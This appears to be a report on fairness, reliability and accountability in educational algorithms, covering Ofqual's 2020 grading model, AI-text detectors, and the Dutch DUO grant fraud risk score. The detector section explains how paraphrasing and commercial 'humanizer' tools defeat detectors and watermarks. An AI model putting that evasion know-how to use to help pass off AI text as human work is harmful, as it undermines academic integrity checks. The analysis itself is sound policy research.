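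The defence is weaker on individual students. Ofqual compared its model with the moderation of coursework, in which exam boards check teachers' marks so that every school applies the same standard. But moderators look at a sample of students' work, and in 2020 nobody outside the school looked at any. Schools were closed and there were only two months between the deadline for grades and results day, so exam boards could not have checked everything. It would have been a much smaller job, though still a large one, to check the roughly 25,000 A-level results that the model had lowered by two or more grades, and most teachers already had mock exams to show.

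Students unhappy with a calculated grade could sit an exam in the autumn and be judged on their own work, but by then most universities had filled their places for the year.

### How the two texts describe fairness

The HLEG Guidelines already existed in 2020, but ALTAI came out after schools had submitted their grades, and UNESCO's Recommendation came later still. Neither the EU nor the UNESCO framework bound Ofqual, but both can be used to examine what it did.

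| Point | HLEG Guidelines and ALTAI | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Fairness has many interpretations, and has a substantive and a procedural side | Fairness goes with social justice and international law (paragraph 28) |
| Benefits | An equal and just distribution of benefits and costs | Access for all, considering age, language, disability, gender and disadvantage (28) |
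| Bias | Individuals and groups should be free from unfair bias | Avoid "reinforcing or perpetuating" discriminatory or biased outcomes (29) |
| Remedy | People can contest a decision and seek redress | "Effective remedy" against discrimination and biased algorithmic decisions (29) |
| Definition | Equal treatment "between individuals or between groups of individuals" | None |

UNESCO's wording on groups is stronger than the EU's. A model that carries a school's past results forward seems clearly to perpetuate an outcome, and a parent at a struggling school could have quoted paragraph 29 against it. Ofqual would have answered that the past results were unequal but not biased. The paragraph does not settle that argument, because UNESCO's member states did not specify when an unequal result counts as biased.

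The expert group paid more attention to method and was more open about the difficulty. Its definition of fairness in ALTAI's glossary covers equal treatment of individuals "or" groups, and leaves the reader to decide which matters more, the hardest part of the problem. Ofqual could cite this definition to claim that it had treated groups equally, and the student who lost her A* could cite it just as correctly to answer that she had not been treated as an individual.

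Neither text covers the meaning of fairness that mattered most to Ofqual, which was fairness to last year's students, whose grades lose value when this year's rise. Both texts mainly address discrimination against people affected by a system now. An exam board could follow either one fully and still let standards drift every year.

### What the texts would have required beforehand

Ofqual could have answered yes to most of ALTAI's questions about fairness:

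- **Other definitions:** Ofqual weighed several. Besides adjustments for particular groups, it considered giving higher grades to schools whose results had been improving. It dropped this because only 0.8% of schools had improved by more than the national average two years in a row, so a trend was a poor guide to the next year.
- **Consultation:** Ofqual received more than 12,500 responses to its first consultation. In a later one, 89% of respondents agreed with its aims, and 54% agreed with giving more weight to statistics than to teachers' grades. Only 45% agreed with leaving out improving schools' trends, though many of the rest had no opinion.
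- **Measurement:** Ofqual tested the model's effect on schools with different intakes and found very small differences. The largest was in GCSE history. If the share of poor white pupils in a school was 10 points higher, the model overestimated the share of pupils with at least a grade 4 by 1.6 points.

Ofqual's record is better than most buyers of school software could show, but the grades were withdrawn after four days. ALTAI's fairness questions steer an organisation towards group averages, which Ofqual had checked thoroughly. They don't cover how to find the people whom the chosen definition of fairness will treat worst, or what to do about them.

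UNESCO's paragraph 26 would have required Ofqual to justify its method as appropriate and proportionate to its aim. Ofqual could have done so for the national distribution of grades, since it had compared eleven approaches. Paragraph 38 would have been more useful to an individual student than the paragraphs on fairness. It says that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and ask a designated member of staff to review and correct it. Ofqual could have briefly explained to the third-ranked student in the history class that the school usually gets two As and two people were ahead of her. A review would have required someone with the time and authority to change her grade, and some of her work to look at.

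Neither text chooses between the three meanings, and principles that also have to cover tutoring apps and plagiarism checks cannot reasonably be expected to. An exam board or ministry has to make the choice itself and can then turn that choice into an operational requirement. For the 2020 model, the requirement could have been that a named examiner looks at a student's mock exam and coursework before results day whenever the calculated grade is two or more grades below the teachers'. The third-ranked student would still have received a B, because her calculated grade was only one grade below her teachers'. With a threshold of one grade, examiners would have had to review about 281,000 A-level results in two months.

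## Reliability: software that detects AI-written essays

Ofqual could test its grading model against the exam results of earlier years. A university that suspects a student of handing in a chatbot's essay can't check its suspicion this way, because it rarely learns for certain who wrote the essay. Many universities have therefore turned to software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many of them already used, added an AI detector in 2023.

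A plagiarism checker points to a source that the teacher and student can compare with the essay, but an AI detector produces a score with no source to check, which makes the result harder for the student to dispute.

### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so the detector uses its own model to calculate how likely each word in the essay was. If nearly every word was likely, the detector rates the essay as probably AI-written. This method can misjudge human writing because people also write predictably, especially in a second language or when following an essay formula a teacher taught them.

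Other detectors are classifiers that developers train on many human-written and AI-written texts to tell the two apart. The program learns small differences in vocabulary and phrasing that a reader would hardly notice. The developer then sets a threshold above which the program flags a text. A lower threshold catches more AI writing but also wrongly flags more students who wrote their own work.

A watermark works differently because the company behind the chatbot has to build it in. Suppose the chatbot secretly divides the vocabulary in half before choosing each word and favours one half. In a 200-word text, a person would pick about 100 words from the favoured halves, give or take 7. If 140 come from the favoured halves, someone who knows the rule can be almost certain that the chatbot wrote the text. The rule can't detect text from other companies' chatbots, and a student can switch to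 one of those.

### Why paraphrasing and new models weaken them

All three methods examine wording, not ideas, so changing the words removes the evidence. If the student in the watermark example rewrites half of the text herself, the count falls to about 120. About one human-written text in 350 would reach that count by chance, which is too many for a university that checks thousands of essays.

Software can also rewrite AI text so that detectors miss it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had the model Gemini 3 Flash write and rewrite abstracts of research articles, and tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. When the model wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram missed under 3% and GPTZero about 15%. After the researchers ran the texts through a "humanizer", a program sold to evade detectors, both detectors missed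 at least 96% of the AI texts. The researchers did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made sense, so a student who uses such a tool may get a lower mark.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) found that detector performance follows a less regular pattern than the commonly assumed decline as models get better at sounding human. They had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained their own classifiers and set each threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts.

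A classifier trained on the model it was tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. One trained only on the same company's older models caught more than 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest in the test. These two differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. A detector that has worked for a year can therefore fail within a week when students switch to a new model. Classifiers trained on OpenAI's latest versions also caught almost no text from GPT-4, an older model.

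A university might try to detect text from every AI model by running a separate classifier for each, an approach Nakajima and Mizuno simulated. Together, their 23 classifiers caught nearly all the AI text but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts, because each classifier added its own mistakes. A single classifier trained on text from all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

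### The arithmetic of false accusations

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags as AI-written. People can easily confuse it with the share of flagged texts that humans wrote, which is what an accused student needs to know.

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, and the detector catches 80 of those. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 honest essays. That makes 89 flags, about 10% of them false. With a rate of 4% it flags 36 honest essays, and about 31% of the flags are false. In general,

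share of false flags = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + sb]

where f is the false positive rate, b the share of essays that AI wrote, and s the share of those that the detector catches. All these figures are illustrative. The next table keeps s at 80% and changes b.

| AI-written essays in 1,000 | Caught | False flags at 1% | Share of flags | False flags at 4% | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 10 | 38% | 39 | 71% |
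| 100 | 80 | 9 | 10% | 36 | 31% |
| 500 | 400 | 5 | 1% | 20 | 5% |

The same software is thus much less trustworthy in a class where hardly anyone cheats. The bottom row is less reassuring than it may look. It is close to the level of AI use that CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* reports for Australia, but using AI is not the same as breaking the rules. As that article points out, a high score may reflect use that the student disclosed. An accusation can therefore be wrong even when the detector has correctly identified AI text.

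Errors also add up over a degree. A student who submits 24 essays to a detector with a 1% false positive rate has a 21% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are random. They may well not be, because the software could repeatedly flag a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, while most of her classmates are never falsely flagged.

### What independent tests found

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, published by Liang and colleagues in July 2023, damaged the reputation of early detectors, and many universities still cite the bias it found. Detectors have changed a great deal since then, and they perform much better in recent tests on unaltered human writing.

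The study closest to student work is *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026). It covers applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays. Almost nobody could have used a chatbot for the 2020 to 2022 applications, so any flag on those was presumably false. GPTZero, which gave the researchers free access, wrongly flagged 0.8% of these applicants, and Pangram 0.3%. The rates per essay were lower. Contrary to the 2023 result, the researchers found no higher rate among international applicants or people who had taken an English test.

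*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, includes a much smaller check. GPTZero and Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts.

| Test | Human texts | False positives | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–22 | GPTZero 0.8% and Pangram 0.3% of applicants | Not measurable |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts, 2009–18 | Pangram 0.02% | Pangram 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
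| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | None by either detector | Pangram 19% and GPTZero 44%; 96% or more after the humanizer |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts from a benchmark | None by either detector | None |

The two findings of zero errors do not establish that the true error rate is zero. With no errors in 306 texts, the true rate could still be about 1%, and with none in 200 it could be 1.5%. In the worked example, rates that high would produce nine or more false accusations. Nakajima and Mizuno's result of one error in 5,000 is far more informative.

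The tests suggest that the best detectors now rarely flag text written entirely by a person. They are much less reliable at identifying AI-written text, so a low score is weak evidence that a student didn't use AI. None of the tests used ordinary coursework, let alone the writing of fourteen-year-olds, and none included Turnitin, the detector in the misconduct case below.

The results also depend on how a university reads the labels. GPTZero can label a text "mixed", and it rates its confidence in each verdict as low, medium or high. Isley and colleagues counted only high-confidence "AI" verdicts. When they also counted "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. The table therefore greatly understates the false positive rate for a lecturer who treats every coloured label as a warning.

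Running a text through a second detector is a weak safeguard. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. Two of its authors also wrote Pangram's technical report. The detectors' results differed on 118 articles, and in 108 of these Pangram flagged an article that GPTZero classified as human-written. Even when two detectors agree, the same formal style may have triggered both.

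### What the vendors claim

GPTZero and Pangram advertise false positive rates below 1%, and the tests above broadly support those claims for text written entirely without AI. Karr and colleagues object that the two detectors flagged 9% and 15% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but they acknowledge that the people who wrote those abstracts may have used AI.

Karr and colleagues' stronger reply concerns assisted writing. When Gemini lightly rewrote human-written abstracts without seeing the articles, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results. They conclude that honest editing is riskier for a student than cheating with a humanizer. That goes a little far, because they asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which is more than correcting grammar. But a student whose teacher allows her to "polish the language" with AI could easily make the same request,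 and the detector's result would not show whether the teacher had allowed it.

According to the University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection*, Turnitin's tool flags a sentence only if it reaches a 98% confidence threshold. The university said it was still seeking details of the tool's error rates and of how the company calculates confidence. Those details matter because a 98% confidence score does not mean that 98% of accused students are guilty. In the worked example, a detector that is right about 99% of honest essays still gets one in ten of its flags wrong.

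Turnitin, which is more careful than some of its customers, warns universities not to use the score as the sole basis for action against a student. It marks scores between 1% and 20% with an asterisk because false positives are more common in that range. Its chief product officer, Chechitelli (2025), defends detection on the grounds stated in her title, *AI detection is about transparency, not perfection*. That is a reasonable case for using a score to start a conversation, but not for using one to prove misconduct.

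### Misconduct cases at the Australian Catholic University

On 31 May 2023, in *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*, the Australian Catholic University (ACU) told staff that a flag from Turnitin's AI detector could not be the only evidence for an allegation. It advised "extreme caution" with scores below 20%. Students could not see the detection report. In later guidance, the university warned that its integrity team would dismiss cases with no other sign of AI use.

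In 2024 the university registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct across nine campuses, about 90% of them related to AI. These figures come from internal documents obtained by the broadcaster ABC (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that AI accounted for about half of the confirmed breaches.

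These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals were about AI, only about 600 were about anything else. If AI made up half of the confirmed breaches, there were at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches in total, even if all 600 other cases were confirmed. So either the documents overstated the AI cases, as Broadley says, or most AI allegations never became confirmed breaches. Some may have ended in the lesser finding of poor academic practice. The university would not tell the ABC how many students it had wrongly accused, and the 6,000 figure should not be read as that number because it counts all referrals.

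Integrity officers asked students for handwritten and typed notes and their internet search histories to rule out AI use. A paramedic student whose essay the software had marked as 84% AI-written supplied dozens of pages of evidence. When he asked to see the university's evidence, he received his own essay without the highlighting. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job.

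Broadley said that the university immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's score was the sole evidence, but emails and documents that the ABC obtained indicate that it regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. Either way, the university's rule applied too late, because the student was already under investigation once a lecturer had lodged a case. A rule against opening a case without other evidence would have protected her from the start.

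An accusation can cause serious harm even without a penalty. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a study of 22 accused students, more than half of whom reported extremely severe anxiety. The sample was small, the accusations covered all kinds of misconduct, and the most distressed students may have been the most likely to volunteer.

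The Australian Catholic University (2025) announced on 12 March 2025 that it would switch off the AI indicator from 17 March, initially as a pilot. Internal documents show it had known of problems with the tool for more than a year. Broadley said the university had also stopped asking for search histories, sped up its investigations and introduced training on the ethical use of AI. She expressed regret for the delays.

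### What replaces the detector

The university still bans unauthorised AI use, and lecturers have continued to refer cases on other evidence since it switched off the software. Its guide, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, lists as signs of AI use made-up references and quotations, which are strong evidence, but also an "absence of typographical errors", which any spellchecker can produce.

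Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays without software, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Shown one essay of each kind, an officer would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. A university that drops a detector and relies on lecturers' hunches may therefore accuse more innocent students and give them even less evidence to examine.

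Curtin University disabled Turnitin's AI detection from 1 January 2026, and the University of Cape Town also decided to stop using AI detection tools. The University of New England went further and changed its assessments. From February 2026, its students may use AI freely in learning tasks, while the tasks that certify their ability take place under controlled conditions, so the university no longer needs an AI detector. Supervised assessment takes staff time and suits a short test better than a ten-week research project, but it removes the need to determine who wrote an essay, which neither software nor lecturers can do reliably.

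### What the EU and UNESCO texts demand of a detector

Neither text bound the Australian university, but both offer standards for judging the software. Under ALTAI's definition, a reliable system must also work on material that was not part of its training or testing. For a detector, that includes text from each new chatbot.

| Point | ALTAI | UNESCO Recommendation | What it would mean for a detector |
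|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Monitor and document it; tell users what level to expect | A method with "rigorous scientific foundations" (paragraph 26) | Published error rates for the version in use |
| Training data | Up to date and representative | Continual evaluation of its quality (71) | Texts from current chatbots and from students of the right age |
| Reliability | Test and document it; check that the system meets its goals | Regular monitoring of robustness, as part of voluntary certification (56) | A new test whenever a major model appears |
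| Reproducibility | Find out which conditions affect it | Nothing | The same essay gets the same score next month |
| Doubtful results | A procedure for low confidence scores | Nothing | No action on Turnitin scores marked with an asterisk |
| Wrong results | Tested fallback plans | A member of staff who can review and correct a decision (38) | A person with the power to close the case at once |

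The High-Level Expert Group on AI also asked whether a system's own operation can invalidate the assumptions behind it. This happens with detectors. Once students know that a university uses one, some buy humanizers, and the software then has to classify texts unlike those it was trained on.

UNESCO's member states agreed in paragraph 122 of the UNESCO text that AI in health should be "safe, effective, efficient, scientifically and medically proven". Paragraph 104, on education, does not mention proof, and a ministry could improve on it by applying the health wording to schools. The text offers more support to a student accused of using AI, because a detector report that only staff can see is hard to reconcile with the explanations promised in paragraph 38.

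Neither text sets a maximum error rate, so a university has to choose its own. It can check fairly easily whether a detector meets that limit by running it on essays from before December 2022, as Isley and colleagues did. If the software flags none of 3,000 old essays, its false positive rate is probably below 0.1%. The university should name a person to run the test, set a date for it before the detector's first real use, and repeat it after each update. Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested within weeks of their study, so a result from last year may describe a version that no longer exists. Before testing, the university should remove names from the essays and agree data protection terms with the supplier, since old essays are still personal data.

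### Outside the high-risk list

The European Commission's draft guidelines leave plagiarism checks on homework off the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. AI detection is probably off the list too, since homework is not a supervised test. If the Commission keeps to the draft, the high-risk rules will probably not lead any authority in the EU to demand a reliability test for detectors used on homework.

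There is a case for treating AI detectors differently from plagiarism checkers. A student can answer a plagiarism report by showing that the matching passage is a properly marked quotation, but to answer an AI score she has to prove that she did not use AI. She therefore has a greater need for the safeguards that apply to high-risk systems, including a stated accuracy and trained human oversight. Making this distinction would require changing the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, because the Act classifies systems by their intended use rather than by how well a student can defend herself against their results.

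The draft would probably still count a detector as high-risk if a supplier built it into software that monitors a supervised exam and flags suspicious answers as candidates type them. Universities need detectors least in these exams, because an invigilator is in the room.

For ordinary coursework, the GDPR and the university's own rules still apply. The two sets of principles also cover any AI system, whatever its risk category, but they are voluntary, so a student at a European university can rely on them only if the university has written them into its misconduct procedure. The most useful addition to that procedure would be a rule requiring evidence other than a detector's score before anyone opens a case.

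## Accountability: fraud checks on Dutch student grants

From 2012 to 2023, DUO, which pays student grants for the Dutch education ministry, used a risk score to help choose which students to check for fraud. The government has admitted that these checks indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and it is repaying about 10,000 people. Much of the information that could have exposed the problem was available years before anyone acted on it.

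### How DUO chose whom to check

Students who live away from their parents, including those who lodge with relatives or friends, get a larger grant than those who live at home. Some students registered at another address but still lived with their parents. Investigators in the Twente region reported cases in 2007, and DUO, its predecessor and several municipalities then developed a way of selecting students for checks.

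DUO later hired Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation that tests algorithms for bias, to examine it. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives the formula:

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

| Factor | What it measures | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | Type of education | 1.2 for the lowest vocational levels, 1.1 for the higher ones, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences, 0.8 for research universities |
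| R₂ | Age combined with distance from the parents' address | Generally higher for younger students and those living closer |
| R₃ | Mismatches between the ages in different records, and how long the student has lived away | Can raise the score |

Suppose two students are the same age and live equally far from their parents, and R₂ and R₃ add up to 100 for both. The one on the lowest vocational course scores 120 and the one at a research university scores 80.

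The score was only the first of four steps:

1. A computer scored everyone who received the larger grant and sorted them into six risk categories.
2. A DUO employee went through the list for a region, usually from the highest score down, and picked students for a visit. Staff skipped student houses, couples and single parents. They looked for students registered near their parents, for example, or in homes with less than 12 square metres per resident.
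3. An outside firm visited the address or questioned the neighbours, and sent DUO a report.
4. DUO decided whether the student really lived there. If not, it reclaimed the excess grant and could add a fine.

Counts of the students affected differ. The education minister's letter to parliament of 1 March 2024 (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2024) reports about 26,800 home visits, with misuse found in roughly a third. A letter of 2 April 2026 (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2026) reports nearly 25,000 students selected and about 10,000 penalised. The later count is probably better, because DUO now has to offer most of these students compensation.

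### Whether the score was AI

The minister told parliament that DUO had not used artificial intelligence, because the system followed fixed rules and did not learn. He was probably right under the AI Act, since a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. The lack of learning does not settle the question, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and it allows but does not require the system to adapt after deployment.

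The word "solely" leaves some doubt. Staff chose the criteria from experience and common sense, but DUO set the weights in 2010 using data on 934 students. It did not document the method, so nobody can now tell how much of the formula came from the data and how much from judgement.

The score would probably fall outside the Act because it was simple arithmetic, even though it was used in sending inspectors to more than 20,000 addresses. If it had counted as AI, it might well have been high-risk, because the Act's list also covers systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits. The GDPR and the ban on discrimination applied either way.

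### Warnings before 2023

Accounting firm PwC investigated the checks for the ministry. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, PwC's report shows that people already knew in 2010 that DUO staff mainly selected vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name", but nobody changed the model. A few years later, DUO noticed "a certain bias" in the outside inspectors' reports and apparently did not act on that either.

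The criteria were public from 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments. The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the data protection authority's predecessor had advised on the bill behind the checks. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about bias. DUO had also claimed it never received any warnings, but Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reports at least three, from two lawyers and a student. Algorithm Audit worked from documents that DUO supplied and could not check whether they were complete, so it could have missed complaints that DUO did not file properly.

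DUO had three other chances to discover the problem:

- **Random checks:** In 2014 and 2017, DUO and the government's auditors checked random samples of students. They used the results to estimate how much money was being lost, and did not test whether the three criteria predicted misuse.
- **The childcare benefits scandal:** The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them with a migration background. In response, DUO reviewed its own model in 2018 or 2019 (Algorithm Audit gives both years). It checked only for direct discrimination, such as the use of nationality, and found none.
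- **A privacy audit:** In October 2021 DUO asked the government's internal auditors to look at how it protected personal data in the checks. They started a year later and reported in September 2023, when the risk score was already out of use. The Auditdienst Rijk, as the service is called, noted that an authorised employee made the final selection.

On 21 June 2023, the broadcaster NOS, the investigative platform Investico and a higher education news agency made the pattern public. They had asked lawyers about their clients in these cases, and 367 of 376 had a migration background. Students choose their lawyers, so the sample was not representative, but the result was a good reason to investigate.

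The minister, Dijkgraaf (2023), announced an independent investigation the same day in *Brief over de disproportionele vertegenwoordiging van studenten met een migratieachtergrond in fraudecontroles*. By the end of the month, DUO had replaced the risk score with random checks.

### What the audits measured

PwC's *Onderzoek Misbruik Uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) had no data on the students' own backgrounds, so it used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. It found that students from areas with a high share were checked more often. Algorithm Audit had considered a similar method and rejected it because students are not typical of the neighbourhoods they live in.

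DUO had no data on its students' origins, but Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, did. In May 2024 it supplied figures on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients, but only for groups of more than ten people so that nobody could identify an individual. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) traces how the share of students with a non-European background changed from one step to the next. These students were born outside Europe or have a parent who was. The figures are for 2014.

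| Group | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the larger grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High-risk according to the score | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |
| Objected to DUO's decision | 1,290 | 85.2% |

(The last row covers everyone who objected during the year, including students who first got the grant after the February date used for the other rows.)

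Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check (about 3.2% against 0.5%). So most of the bias arose in the second step, when staff chose whom to check from the list. Even among students with high-risk scores, staff picked those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often.

In 2019 these students were no longer more likely to get a high-risk score, partly because DUO did not know many of their parents' addresses and put those cases in a separate category. Staff still selected these students 3.6 times as often.

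The human step, which the government's auditors had noted, made the discrimination worse, although the AI Act and both sets of principles treat human oversight as a protection. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice among individual employees and pointed to their instructions, which told them to look for students living near their parents even though the risk score already counted distance. In 2014, students living in the same postcode area as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

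This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Algorithm Audit did not investigate how the bias in the manual step arose, and the list showed employees each student's name. Given what people at DUO knew in 2010 about surnames, prejudice is still a possible cause.

### Whether the checks worked

In 2014, DUO found misuse among 38.9% of the students its method selected, compared with 3.6% of a random sample. At those rates, finding one case takes about 28 random visits, or fewer than three with DUO's method.

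The figures by origin seem to help DUO too. The table implies that DUO found misuse by about 60% of the students it checked who had a non-European background, and by only 17% of the others. If staff had picked the first group purely out of prejudice, its rate would probably have been lower, because they would have visited many students without good reason.

There are three problems with this defence. First, "misuse" means whatever DUO concluded from the visits, and nobody has been able to test whether the visits were biased. Second, Algorithm Audit could not establish whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because the random samples contained only about 14 cases of misuse in 2014 and 11 in 2017. Third, students with a non-European background who had done nothing wrong were still three times as likely to get a visit as those of Dutch origin. A high success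 rate does not help them, just as Ofqual's good group averages did not help individual students who got the wrong grade.

The small samples also weaken the ministry's conclusion that age and type of education were unsuitable criteria, because a real link could easily go undetected in 14 cases. Even so, the samples show that DUO had no good evidence for its criteria. That was enough to make the checks unlawful, because DUO had to justify them.

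### From apology to repayment

On 1 March 2024, eight months after the news reports, Dijkgraaf apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) goes further and calls the profiling both racial and socio-economic discrimination. The socio-economic charge concerns the weight for type of education, which by design gave vocational students a higher risk score than university students.

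In April the minister sent personal apologies to about 5,000 students and invited them to talk. Only 83 came to the eleven meetings.

The courts then made repayment hard to avoid. On 29 October 2024 the Overijssel district court ruled that DUO could not use the evidence from one student's check because it had selected the student in a discriminatory way. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled its decision. On 11 November the data protection authority found that DUO had broken the GDPR, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The Dutch technology news site Computable reports that the authority considered the processing unlawful because it saw no objective justification for the selection criteria.

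The same day, a new minister, Eppo Bruins, announced that DUO would reverse all the fines and grant repayments imposed between 2012 and June 2023 because of the risk-based checks. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) estimates that the reversal will affect 10,000 students and cost just over €47 million, an average of about €4,700 each, plus €14 million to carry out.

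Some of this money will go to people who cheated. Bruins called that undesirable, but he could not separate them from the others because the evidence was unusable and DUO could no longer find out where someone had lived years earlier. He was right to repay without waiting for students to apply, since by then only 23 people had asked DUO to reopen a closed case.

DUO began repaying in September 2025. In April 2026 the minister, now Rianne Letschert, accepted that the state was also liable for damage such as the mental health problems many students had reported. Students who had a visit but no penalty are to be offered €500, and those with a penalty €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment. This is expected to cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration. The ministry expects to finish the repayments in 2028 and the last damages cases in 2030.

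### Who knew, and who could act

| What was known | Who knew | Who could have acted | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff mostly picked students with foreign-sounding names (2010) | DUO | DUO and the ministry | 13 years, until the risk score was dropped |
| The three criteria (2012) | Anyone who read the parliamentary papers | Parliament and the ministry | 11 years |
| The results of the 2014 random sample | DUO and the government's auditors | DUO | About 10 years, until Algorithm Audit tested the criteria |
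| Nearly all the lawyers' clients had a migration background (2023) | Lawyers, then journalists | The minister | Less than two weeks after publication |
| The students' origins | Statistics Netherlands | DUO, by asking for the figures | 11 months after the news reports |
| The checks had discriminated (March 2024) | The ministry | The minister | 8 months to decide on repayment, 18 to start it |

The lawyers could see a pattern but could not stop the checks. DUO, which could have stopped them, had no data on students' origin and requested them only for the investigation that followed the news reports. Objections did not help either, because DUO handled each one separately. Algorithm Audit found that objections succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin, so a reviewer of the procedure would have seen nothing wrong with it, even though over 80% of those objecting in 2014 had a non-European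 background.

### What would have shortened the chain

The table turns these failures into operational requirements, mostly written for a body like DUO. The intervals are suggestions.

| Requirement | Who does what, and when | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| A register of systems | A named manager lists every system that selects people, AI or not, before its first use | Outsiders could have found the score and its purpose in one place |
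| Logs | The employee records the reason for each selection, and the agency keeps it until the time for claims has passed | Auditors could have seen why staff picked particular students |
| Tests of outcomes by group | The statistics office compares groups at every step once a year, and the manager stops the checks if the gap exceeds a limit set in advance | The 2014 figures could have exposed the problem in 2015 |
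| A person who answers complaints | One official reads every complaint about discrimination, replies within a month and reports the total to the ministry each quarter | The warnings from the lawyers and the student would have reached the same desk |
| An explanation | DUO's decision tells the student why it selected her | She could have challenged the selection as well as the inspector's report |
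| Repayment | Once the agency knows that a method was unlawful, it reopens all similar decisions itself within a fixed period | Students would not have waited 18 months for the first payments |

Testing outcomes by group would probably have saved the most time. In the fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act, a deployer has to predict which groups a system could harm, but the DUO case shows the need to measure the harm once the system is running. A single school rarely has enough students for such a test, or the right to use the data. If colleges used a risk score to decide whose absences to investigate, the ministry or the statistics office would have to compare results across many colleges.

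The register has to cover more than AI. In 2024 a member of parliament asked the government for a list of all its fraud profiles that used level of education. The government replied that it could not provide one because its register of algorithms was incomplete (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

Keeping logs conflicts with privacy because every record of a home visit is sensitive. But missing records also hurt students. Up to 4,000 people received home visits during trials between 2009 and 2012, and DUO does not know exactly who they are, so they have to come forward to be compensated. An agency could delete the inspector's notes early and keep only the student's name, the reason for selection and the outcome.

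The explanation would need to go further than Article 86 of the AI Act, which probably would not have covered DUO's score. DUO could also have argued that its decision relied on the inspector's report, not the score.

### Accountability in the two texts

| Point | HLEG Guidelines and ALTAI | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The organisation, and the decision-maker for each trade-off | People and organisations, according to their role (paragraph 42); AI systems should not get legal personality (68) |
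| Audit | Traceable, and open to independent auditors | Auditable and traceable (43) |
| Negative effects | Identify, report and reduce them; protect those who raise concerns | Impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers (43) |
| Trade-offs | Reason about them openly, record them and keep reviewing them | No separate rule under this principle |
| Redress | Accessible ways to obtain it, with attention to vulnerable people | States should have harm investigated and redressed (55) |

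UNESCO's member states were most concerned that somebody could blame an AI system, so their text requires that responsibility always lead back to a person or a legal body. In the DUO case nobody tried to blame the system. Dijkgraaf told parliament that he was ultimately responsible, and his successors agreed to cover the cost. But a minister had been responsible for DUO since 2012, and this did not bring the problem to light any sooner. Knowing who is responsible helps mainly after someone has discovered the harm.

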